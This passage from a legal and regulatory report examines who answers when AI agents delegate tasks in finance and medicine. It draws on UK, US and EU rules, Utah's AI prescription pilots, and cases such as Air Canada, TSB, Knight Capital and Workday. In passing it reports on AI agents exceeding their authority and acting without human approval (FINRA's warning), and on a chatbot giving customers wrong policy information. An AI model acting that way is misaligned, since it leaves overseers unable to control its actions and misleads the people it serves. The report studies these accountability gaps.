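In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had already criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year on the consumer protection rules and the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026) reports that lawyers called on the FCA later that month to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked in its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, how the regime applies where supply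 chains are complex and include unregulated technology companies.

The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the criticism in April, saying that they would intervene in proportion to the risk and that existing frameworks already apply to AI (FIN, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA chose to publish examples rather than new rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, presents good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. O’Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

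On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for companies that develop or use agents, soon after a joint statement with other UK regulators on personal AI agents. As Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require in real time and under stress. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the FCA expects firms to consider the resilience of their commercial partners' services as well as their own.

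For the refused loan, F would therefore have to know that its orchestrator can lead to agents F has never assessed. F could not defend itself by saying that the vendor designed the orchestrator that way. According to the page, a technology company whose agents carry out regulated activities still needs authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider, so G should check its own position. Much of the remaining advice concerns customers who send their own agents to a bank. The bank should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it instructs.

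David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The agentic page, published six days later, does not seem to solve this problem. It confirms that senior managers remain accountable, which the firms that responded to Mills had not disputed, and lists what they should understand. It does not specify how many refusals a bank should recheck, or whether a manager may ever allow agents to choose their own suppliers.

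The FCA has some reason to be cautious, because an exact checklist would protect any manager who completed it, even if their system obviously needed something else. TheCityUK reports that some of its members would like illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others want any clarification to address clearly defined problems, backed by evidence. A worked example with two suppliers and an undetected error would probably help more than another general statement, without changing the legal test.

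### Supervisors and certificates in the United States

US securities rules also identify individuals, but in narrower roles. Rule 3110 of FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a firm to designate a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, for each type of business. The firm must also assign every registered employee to a supervisor and record the supervisors' names and dates of service. An AI agent is not a registered employee, so the firm does not have to assign it a supervisor. If an agent recommended an unsuitable investment, that line of business would still have a principal responsible for supervising it, and the firm's supervisory system would still have to be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. This raises much the same question as in Britain. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that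 agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or reason through so many steps that their decisions are hard to audit.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital after the firm's software flooded the market with unintended orders in 2012. The controls generally have to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker cannot leave them to a supplier. Such controls suit an agent chain because a limit on order size works the same way whether the mistake came from the orchestrator or from an agent four steps away. The chief executive can certify the limit without knowing which agents are in the chain. A wrong refusal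 is harder to block because no simple threshold distinguishes it from a correct one.

The main American text for bank lending was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other banking agencies, and it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

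SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving" in a passage quoted by the law firm Davis Polk. The agencies promised to ask soon for information about how banks use these models. Banks are still expected to control them. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the software vendor Roval AI, points to the sentence after the exclusion, under which a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for tools the guidance does not cover.

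If F were a large American bank, the guidance would apply to parts of the chain. It would cover a conventional statistical model that produced G's estimate, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor stresses that buying a vendor's model does not outsource the risk. F would be expected to understand the model as far as possible and monitor its performance. The orchestrator would be out of scope as agentic AI. K's sorting would be out of scope if it used a large language model. It would also be out of scope if it used a fixed list of keywords, since KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the new definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based processes. Both methods would be excluded even though a bank can inspect only the keyword list line by line.

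Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expects the exclusion to remove uncertainty and help banks innovate, but American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that it leaves bankers to sort out concerns about agents on their own. On accountability, the objection seems stronger, because guidance of this kind does not have the force of law and does not make a named officer answerable as the British conduct rules do.

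### The management body and the algorithm in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives a financial firm's management body, normally its board, ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk. Members of the body must keep their knowledge up to date. The firm must also create a role to monitor its contracts with technology suppliers or make a member of senior management responsible for overseeing them. National law determines when authorities can penalise individual board members. Because a board is made up of natural persons, DORA comes closer than the GDPR to holding a human responsible, but it still allows some of the collective responsibility that Britain wanted to abandon.

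DORA is more demanding about supply chains. A bank remains fully responsible for compliance when it uses a supplier, and it must keep a register of its technology contracts and assess the risks of long or complex chains of subcontractors. If G supports a critical function, the bank's contract must state whether G may subcontract that work. A European bank that complied would probably know about K if G used it regularly. But a supplier that an agent found for a single task might not be covered, because DORA defines technology services as those provided "on an ongoing basis".

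The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are the most specific about people. Before an investment firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, a person designated by senior management must authorise the change. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. These rules would transfer quite well to an orchestrator that refuses loans, though G or K could still change an agent without the designated person knowing.

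When a firm reports a trade to its regulator, it must identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, so the report can contain an algorithm's identifying code in place of a human trader's identifier. The FDA does not accept a machine's mark as a signature, but the algorithm's code has a different purpose. It identifies the system that made the decision, while the authorisation before deployment identifies the human who allowed the system to make it.

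## Medical device law: the person responsible for compliance and the clinician

A hospital that lets agents adjust infusions relies on two people whom device law recognises. They are the manufacturer's employee responsible for compliance, who makes sure that somebody checks a device before the company sells it, and the clinician who treats the patient. European law describes the employee's role in detail. Whether American law regulates a piece of software depends partly on the clinician's role.

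### The PRRC in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires a manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) within its organisation. The PRRC needs either four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or one year's experience and a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) adds that the experience should be recent and substantive, so someone who has only filed documents and shadowed colleagues does not qualify. This guidance is non-binding advice from a committee of member states' representatives. The manufacturer registers the PRRC's name and contact details in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and must update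 them within a week of any change.

The PRRC must at least ensure that:

- someone checks, under the company's quality management system, that devices conform before their release
- the technical documentation and the EU declaration of conformity exist and stay up to date
- the manufacturer monitors its devices after sale
- it reports serious incidents and safety corrective actions
- devices in clinical investigations have the required signed safety statement

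The word "ensure" leaves room for delegation. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that the PRRC need not perform these tasks personally. The guidance suggests auditing or sampling the work of others. A company with several PRRCs must set out in writing who is responsible for what.

For software, a release is normally a new version. Suppose G, the company that calculates the new dose in the worked chain, sells its dose calculator as a medical device. Its PRRC might confirm that a version has passed its tests, and that version might then calculate ten thousand doses before the next release. The PRRC answers for the process behind the calculator, but not for any patient's treatment. The role is more distant than that of the qualified person who certifies every batch of a medicine.

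The PRRC does not take over the manufacturer's liability either. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the manufacturer remains responsible for demonstrating that a device conforms. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for compensation claims, and it sets no penalty for the PRRC personally. The Johner Institute quotes a German offence of failing to have a PRRC available, but the company commits that offence, not the PRRC. A PRRC who knowingly hid incident reports might still be liable under national law.

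Unlike the overseer under the EU AI Act, the PRRC has explicit protection at work. They must "suffer no disadvantage" within the organisation for doing the job properly, which, according to the guidance, rules out dismissing them for it. The manufacturer should also give them the information they need, such as any known failures to conform. But the Regulation does not expressly allow a PRRC to veto a release.

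A small manufacturer, with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, can contract an outside PRRC instead of having one on staff. That person must be "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Under the guidance, this means being able to react in time, not being on call day and night.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to keep the role but loosen these conditions. Manufacturers would no longer have to prove a PRRC's expertise through the listed degrees and years of experience, and a small firm's outside PRRC would still have to be available, but not permanently and continuously. This would save small firms money, but a start-up that updates its agent every week especially needs a PRRC who is readily available.

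### Management responsibility in the United States

The US Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, replaced most of the FDA's quality rules for devices with an international standard, ISO 13485. The standard gives responsibility to "top management", which can be one person or a group. Top management must provide resources, review the quality system at planned intervals and define who has authority over what. It must also appoint a member of management as its representative. The representative must ensure that the company documents its processes, report on how well they work and promote awareness of the rules.

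This representative resembles a PRRC but needs no particular degree or number of years in the field. Both jobs concern the quality system, not individual patients. Executives can also face prosecution under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which applies to devices as well as drugs.

Under the standard, a manufacturer that outsources a process remains responsible for it, must control it in proportion to the risk, and needs a written quality agreement. The old American rules kept internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews out of routine inspections, but the new ones do not. An FDA inspector could therefore ask G for its assessment of K. If G's agent had picked K at run time, G would have no assessment to show.

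### Advice that a clinician can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the American definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, and it must work with medical information and make its recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

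The exemption depends on a competent human receiving the output. If G's agent shows a doctor a suggested dose, the formula and the weight it used, G might not be selling a device. A doctor who reads "154 kg" while standing next to a slim patient will probably notice the mistake.

If G's agent sends the same suggestion to an orchestrator, the exemption no longer applies. An orchestrator is not a health care professional, and one that applies the dose within seconds relies entirely on the suggestion. G's calculation may be the same in both cases, but it would be a regulated device only when another agent receives it.

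A vendor might try to restore the exemption by putting a doctor at the end of the chain. The orchestrator could display "New dose: 15.4 milligrams per hour, based on current weight" and wait for approval. But the doctor could not review the basis of this advice without seeing the weight, its unit and where it came from. The agents would have to pass K's reading up the chain with the result, which the A2A format does not require. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA also doubts that a professional can review the basis of advice in an urgent situation.

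A disclaimer that G's product is for doctors only would not settle the matter, because the FDA looks at how a company actually promotes and sells a product when it determines the intended use. An agent card that invites requests from other agents would be evidence against G's disclaimer.

Europe has no equivalent exemption. In a 2017 case brought by Snitem, a French industry association, the CJEU held that software that only helps doctors to prescribe can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses or dangerous drug combinations, even though it does not act on the body. A European manufacturer therefore keeps its duties, including having a PRRC, however carefully a clinician reviews the software's advice.

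### Running the changed dose through both systems

A weight of 154 pounds is about 70 kilograms. If the drug's dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour, G's agent should return 7 milligrams per hour. Because K's sub-agent reads the figure as kilograms, G's agent returns 15.4, and the orchestrator sets the pump to that rate.

| Link | Device in the EU? | Device in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Yes | Yes |
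| Orchestrator that sets the dose | Yes, because it controls the pump | Yes |
| G's agent, which calculates the dose | Yes | Yes, when it sends the result to another agent |
| K's agent, which reads and forwards the weight | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent that only books the infusion | No | No |

K's agent is probably not a device because it only handles data. The CJEU accepted in the Snitem case that a module that only collects, stores or transmits data is not a device. The American statute similarly excludes software that transfers, displays or converts the format of data from other devices without interpreting the data. It also excludes administrative software such as appointment schedules. Unlike an agent that forwards a weight, one that forwards a command to a pump controls another device, so it is likely to count as a device itself.

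These boundaries depend on a product's purpose, but a product with a harmless purpose can still cause harm. If a scheduling agent postpones a blood test by six hours, the orchestrator could adjust a dose based on outdated results. Device law would not require anyone to answer for the scheduling agent. The hospital would still owe the patient a duty of care under ordinary negligence law, and the agent's supplier might be liable to the hospital under their contract.

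K's mistake can still be G's responsibility. Both systems expect a device manufacturer to control its suppliers, so G should have tested how its calculator handles data from outside. G's PRRC had a realistic chance to prevent this kind of error by asking before release whether the calculator rejects a weight without a unit, or one more than double the last recorded value. The PRRC could not have known about this patient and had no realistic chance to intervene in this case.

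The pump's own limits may not help. Many hospital pumps store maximum doses, but a limit per kilogram would allow this dose, because 15.4 milligrams per hour is correct for someone who weighs 154 kilograms. An absolute maximum, or an alarm when a dose suddenly doubles, would work better.

The clinician's accountability depends on the order. Doctors already write orders that let nurses adjust an infusion within a range. If the new dose falls within that range, the doctor is accountable for setting the range too wide. If it falls outside, no clinician ordered the dose. A court would ask what a reasonable practitioner would have done, and it would be hard to blame a doctor or nurse for missing a change that took a few seconds. It is easier to fault the hospital for letting the orchestrator control the pump without an upper limit.

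### Who made the combination?

If a vendor sells the orchestrator, the calculator and the link to the pump as one product for controlling infusions, it is the manufacturer of the whole product in both systems. Article 22 of the European regulation also covers companies that combine existing devices and sell them together. If one of the devices lacks the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules, or if the combination does not suit the devices' original purposes, the company takes on a manufacturer's duties. The Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that these include appointing a PRRC.

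In the worked chain, however, the hospital connected the parts for its own patients and sells nothing. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the Regulation, including Article 15, so the hospital would not need a PRRC. It would still have to meet the relevant safety requirements, run a quality management system and document why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital could do this for a combination that its engineers planned, but hardly for one that the orchestrator assembled a moment earlier. In that case, it would lose the exemption and face a manufacturer's full duties, which it could not meet either.

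American law is less clear about the hospital. The FDA's quality rules can treat someone who assembles a finished device as its manufacturer, but the agency generally lets practitioners decide how to use devices that are lawfully on the market. An unplanned combination of agents fits neither approach well.

The records should at least prove the overdose. The pump's log would show the dose and the time, and the admission record might show the weight in pounds. In Europe, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities. American hospitals must report to the FDA any death that a device may have caused, and must usually report serious injuries to the manufacturer. But these reports concern devices, so they would probably name the pump or G's calculator. K would appear only if G investigated the source of the weight and could still identify it.

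### Device law and the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs this assessment, so G's calculator would be high-risk. G would be both its manufacturer under device law and its provider under the AI Act. G could combine the technical documentation for both laws, and one notified body could assess compliance with both.

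Together, the two laws involve three human roles. G employs or contracts the PRRC, the hospital assigns an overseer, as the AI Act requires deployers to do, and a clinician treats the patient. One nurse might be both overseer and clinician, which could be efficient, but a nurse who looks after six patients may have little time to watch the orchestrator.

A combination that a hospital makes for itself under Article 5(5) needs no notified body, so it does not enter the high-risk category by this route. The hospital would have to assign an overseer for G's calculator but perhaps not for the combination that controls the pump, even though the combination is more dangerous.

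The Commission's December 2025 proposal would change this relationship too. It would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of regulated products, where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Manufacturers would then follow one main set of rules, but the hospital's duty to assign an overseer would disappear unless new legislation restored it. Under the current text, that duty begins in August 2028.

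### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah already lets AI do part of a prescriber's job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the telehealth company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with what the company's proposal calls a "multi-agent AI system". The patient photographs a pill bottle or label, and an outside company verifies their identity. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and can then send a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not renew controlled substances.

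If the database shows a different dose from the label, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. The system may not change a dose itself, so the changed dose in the worked chain would have had to go to a human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* give a sensible reason for such limits, which is that the office is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

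Human review decreases in three phases. Under the original plan, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later made the first phase stricter by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately before it can advance.

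The scheme assigns responsibility unusually clearly. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Each prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record. Patients keep their right to sue.

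But under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline that physician solely for being the "named prescriber" of renewals, provided the physician does not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that licensing standards for these professionals remain "untouched". Taken literally, the clause also gives the physician a reason not to call the pharmacist about a doubtful renewal, since the call could end the protection.

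A patient could still sue the named doctor for malpractice. In the third phase, however, that doctor would never see at least nine out of ten renewals, and there is no established standard for how carefully someone should supervise prescriptions issued in their name. The company and its insurer are therefore more likely to pay than the doctor. Doctronic promised to log every decision point in its system. Those logs should help establish what went wrong, but they would not be evidence that a human had considered the case.

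In April 2026 eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the scheme's immediate suspension, warning that patients who renew medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase but did not address the board's concern about later phases. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

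Early results were encouraging. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. But physicians checked everything during this period, and a reviewer's agreement with the AI does not prove that the reviewer would have caught a misleading record.

Utah can waive only its own rules. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, notes that FDA device law still applies. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

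The decision-support exemption might cover Doctronic's system in the first phase, if the reviewing physician can see the basis for each renewal. It seems unlikely to cover the third phase, in which most renewals go straight to a pharmacy. The same software could therefore become a medical device without any change to its code, because physicians would no longer review most renewals first.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals with a pilot, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), in which Nolla Health's system issues first-time prescriptions for topical acne treatments. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 after they are issued, and then check only samples. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the article, asks whether the system is a medical device and whether federal law allows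 AI to prescribe at all. Nolla's claim to the exemption looks weaker than Doctronic's, because its system analyses photographs of patients' faces, which probably count as medical images.

ABC News reports that other states are also experimenting, with Texas and Wyoming waiving rules for AI and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere introducing bills to license AI medical services. Such a licence could remove the need for a physician's name on the prescription. If it did, patients would lose a named individual to hold responsible, although that physician might have known nothing about their case.

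## Enforcement and court cases where a task had been delegated

Utah promised in advance not to discipline a physician merely because the physician's name was on a prescription that software had issued. Most authorities and courts consider delegation only after something has gone wrong and someone blames a program or a supplier. None of the leading cases involves AI agents delegating to other AI agents, but firm F and its managers would be tempted to use several of the same defences.

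### Blaming the software

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that the policy did not cover completed trips. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

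In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and said customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

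The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, so it did not need to find out who had built the chatbot or how it worked, and Air Canada did not explain. A chain of five agents behind the chat window would presumably have made no difference. But the refused loan applicant would struggle to use the same legal ground, because Moffatt had reasonably relied on a false statement. An applicant who reads that they have no regular income knows this is wrong and does not rely on it.

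According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic medicines in Michigan, had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records. Inspectors who visited in October 2025 told her that, before selling anything, the firm should have validated its manufacturing process, which means collecting evidence that the process reliably produces medicines of the required quality. She answered that she had not known about this requirement because the agent she used had never mentioned it.

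The FDA did not accept this as an excuse. It cited the quality unit's duties, because nobody had properly reviewed what the agents wrote. The agency addressed the letter to the owner by name but imposed no fine, and the firm had already stopped production. If the owner doesn't correct the violations, the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction. The letter would have been severe even without the AI, since the inspectors also found that the building had insects and that the firm had released medicines without testing them for microbes. Still, Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* identifies the letter as the agency's first warning letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool.

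Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, believes the FDA objected not to the use of AI drafts but to the fact that nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise that the drafts were wrong. The FDA's remedy, clearance by an authorised human in the quality unit, is therefore harder to apply than it sounds. Comparing two documents is enough to find a misplaced decimal point, but a reviewer will notice a missing legal requirement only if they already know it should be there.

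### Relying on assurances

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data from a computer platform run by Lloyds to a new one. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully. TSB had engaged SABIS, an IT business in the same banking group, to build and operate the platform. SABIS in turn relied on 85 suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts.

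The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, records how assurances passed up this chain. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to him that it expected the platform to be ready and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed five days later. Most of these assurances came with a list of unfinished tests or tasks. On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a written attestation that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received Abarca's paragraph about SABIS in a 972-page memorandum, but it never received SABIS's letter.

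The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB followed the outsourcing rules. It set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He could not rely on the fact that the suppliers' contracts met the PRA's requirements, and he should have checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

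The FCA and the PRA had already fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The regulators could not fine SABIS because they have no enforcement powers over it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* explains.

SABIS's letter closely resembles the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues recommend for agents. The PRA's decision suggests that whoever receives such a report must also examine how the sender did the checking. If G assured the bank that K's sorting was accurate, the head of retail lending would need some evidence of how G knew.

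Abarca had a better chance to discover the problem than that manager would have. A report to TSB's board in October 2017 warned that the bank did not understand the risks from SABIS's suppliers, and several services that moved to the new platform early had problems. He also had twelve days between SABIS's letter and his attestation, whereas the orchestrator in the worked chain refuses the loan within seconds.

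Knight Capital, an American broker, used a router that received "parent" orders from other parts of its trading system and split them into "child" orders for the exchanges, much as an orchestrator divides a task, though with fixed rules. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had left that function unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight's staff had roughly an hour and a half to catch the problem.

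On 1 August 2012, new orders activated the old function. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the router had already filled the parent orders, but this information did not reach the router. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading had started, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on them too. Knight had people present who could intervene, but they did not know what to stop, and the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect the router. The SEC criticised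 Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the cause.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said it was the first case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC charged only the company. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, but the certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Before signing, the chief executive had received a report with similar certifications from eight senior employees, but the reviews behind it had not covered the possibility of a router malfunction.

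### When the vendor or the user answers

Air Canada, TSB and Knight all answered for systems they used in their own business. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant instead sued the company that supplied the software. Employers use Workday's platform to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

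American federal law prohibits such discrimination by employers and by "any agent of" an employer. Workday argued that the law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday, not its software, was the agent. She reasoned that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a human or software carries out that function.

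At the hearing, the judge described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool without knowing this do not discriminate intentionally, so if the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge read "agent" in a way that closes this gap, much as the CJEU did with "decision" in SCHUFA. Her order also suggests a limit to this reading, because she distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way".

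In 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that disadvantage them unintentionally. HR Dive reports that the judge rejected this argument in 2026.

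On 22 June 2026 the judge in Mobley v. Workday also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. In early July, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. At that point no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday had no penalty to pay.

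The timeline also records a ruling that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it. A company can therefore test for what the applicants want to know and lawfully withhold the results from them. If F's lawyers commissioned tests of the orchestrator, F might also be able to withhold the results in an American court.

A later appeal, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, involved a consumer's AI agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop on websites. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon tried to block the assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays during the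 appeal kept it from ever taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Perplexity had argued that none of its own computers ever contacted Amazon's and that the assistant acted at the user's direction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court largely agreed. Under the CFAA, only a person can "access" a computer, and here that person was the user, who used the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's defence succeeded where Air Canada's had failed, partly because Perplexity could point to a human who had directed the software.

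The court stressed that it was not creating a general regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Bristows' *Agentic AI* points out that supplier liability matters especially to customers, whose contracts may give them very little recourse if an agent misbehaves.

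The ruling also depends on how the product connects to websites. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run such agents to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' sites. In the worked chain, G's sub-agent contacts K without going through an employee's browser, so the court's reasoning gives little support for treating F's employee as the person who accessed K's system.

### Individuals and companies

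| Case | Who had to answer | Individual named | Evidence that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The airline | None | The customer's screenshot |
| Purolea | The firm and its owner | The owner, without a personal penalty | Her own statements to inspectors |
| TSB | The bank and a senior manager | The chief information officer, whom the PRA fined | The supplier's letter and his attestation |
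| Knight Capital | The broker | None | Unread emails and the history of the code |
| Workday | The vendor, if the applicants win | None | Still in dispute |
| Perplexity | Nobody so far | None | A description of which computers communicated |

Only Abarca was fined personally. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the management of the migration, and he was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, so the PRA did not have to work out afterwards who was responsible. However, recording a person's responsibilities in advance does not guarantee that they will be penalised. The American market access rule also singled out Knight's chief executive, but the SEC treated the faulty certificate as the company's violation.

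American discrimination law deliberately exempts some individuals from liability. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit decided that supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main federal statutes. It reasoned that an employer that must pay damages will quickly correct its staff. Judge Lin found that this reasoning does not apply to Workday, because customers are not alleged to have tight control over Workday or its tools.

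Whether an individual was held accountable therefore seems to depend more on the applicable law and the authority's choices than on the length of the delegation chain, though six cases are too few to establish a pattern. TSB's chief information officer and Knight also settled, so no court reviewed the regulators' reasoning about either of them.

### Choices that no human made

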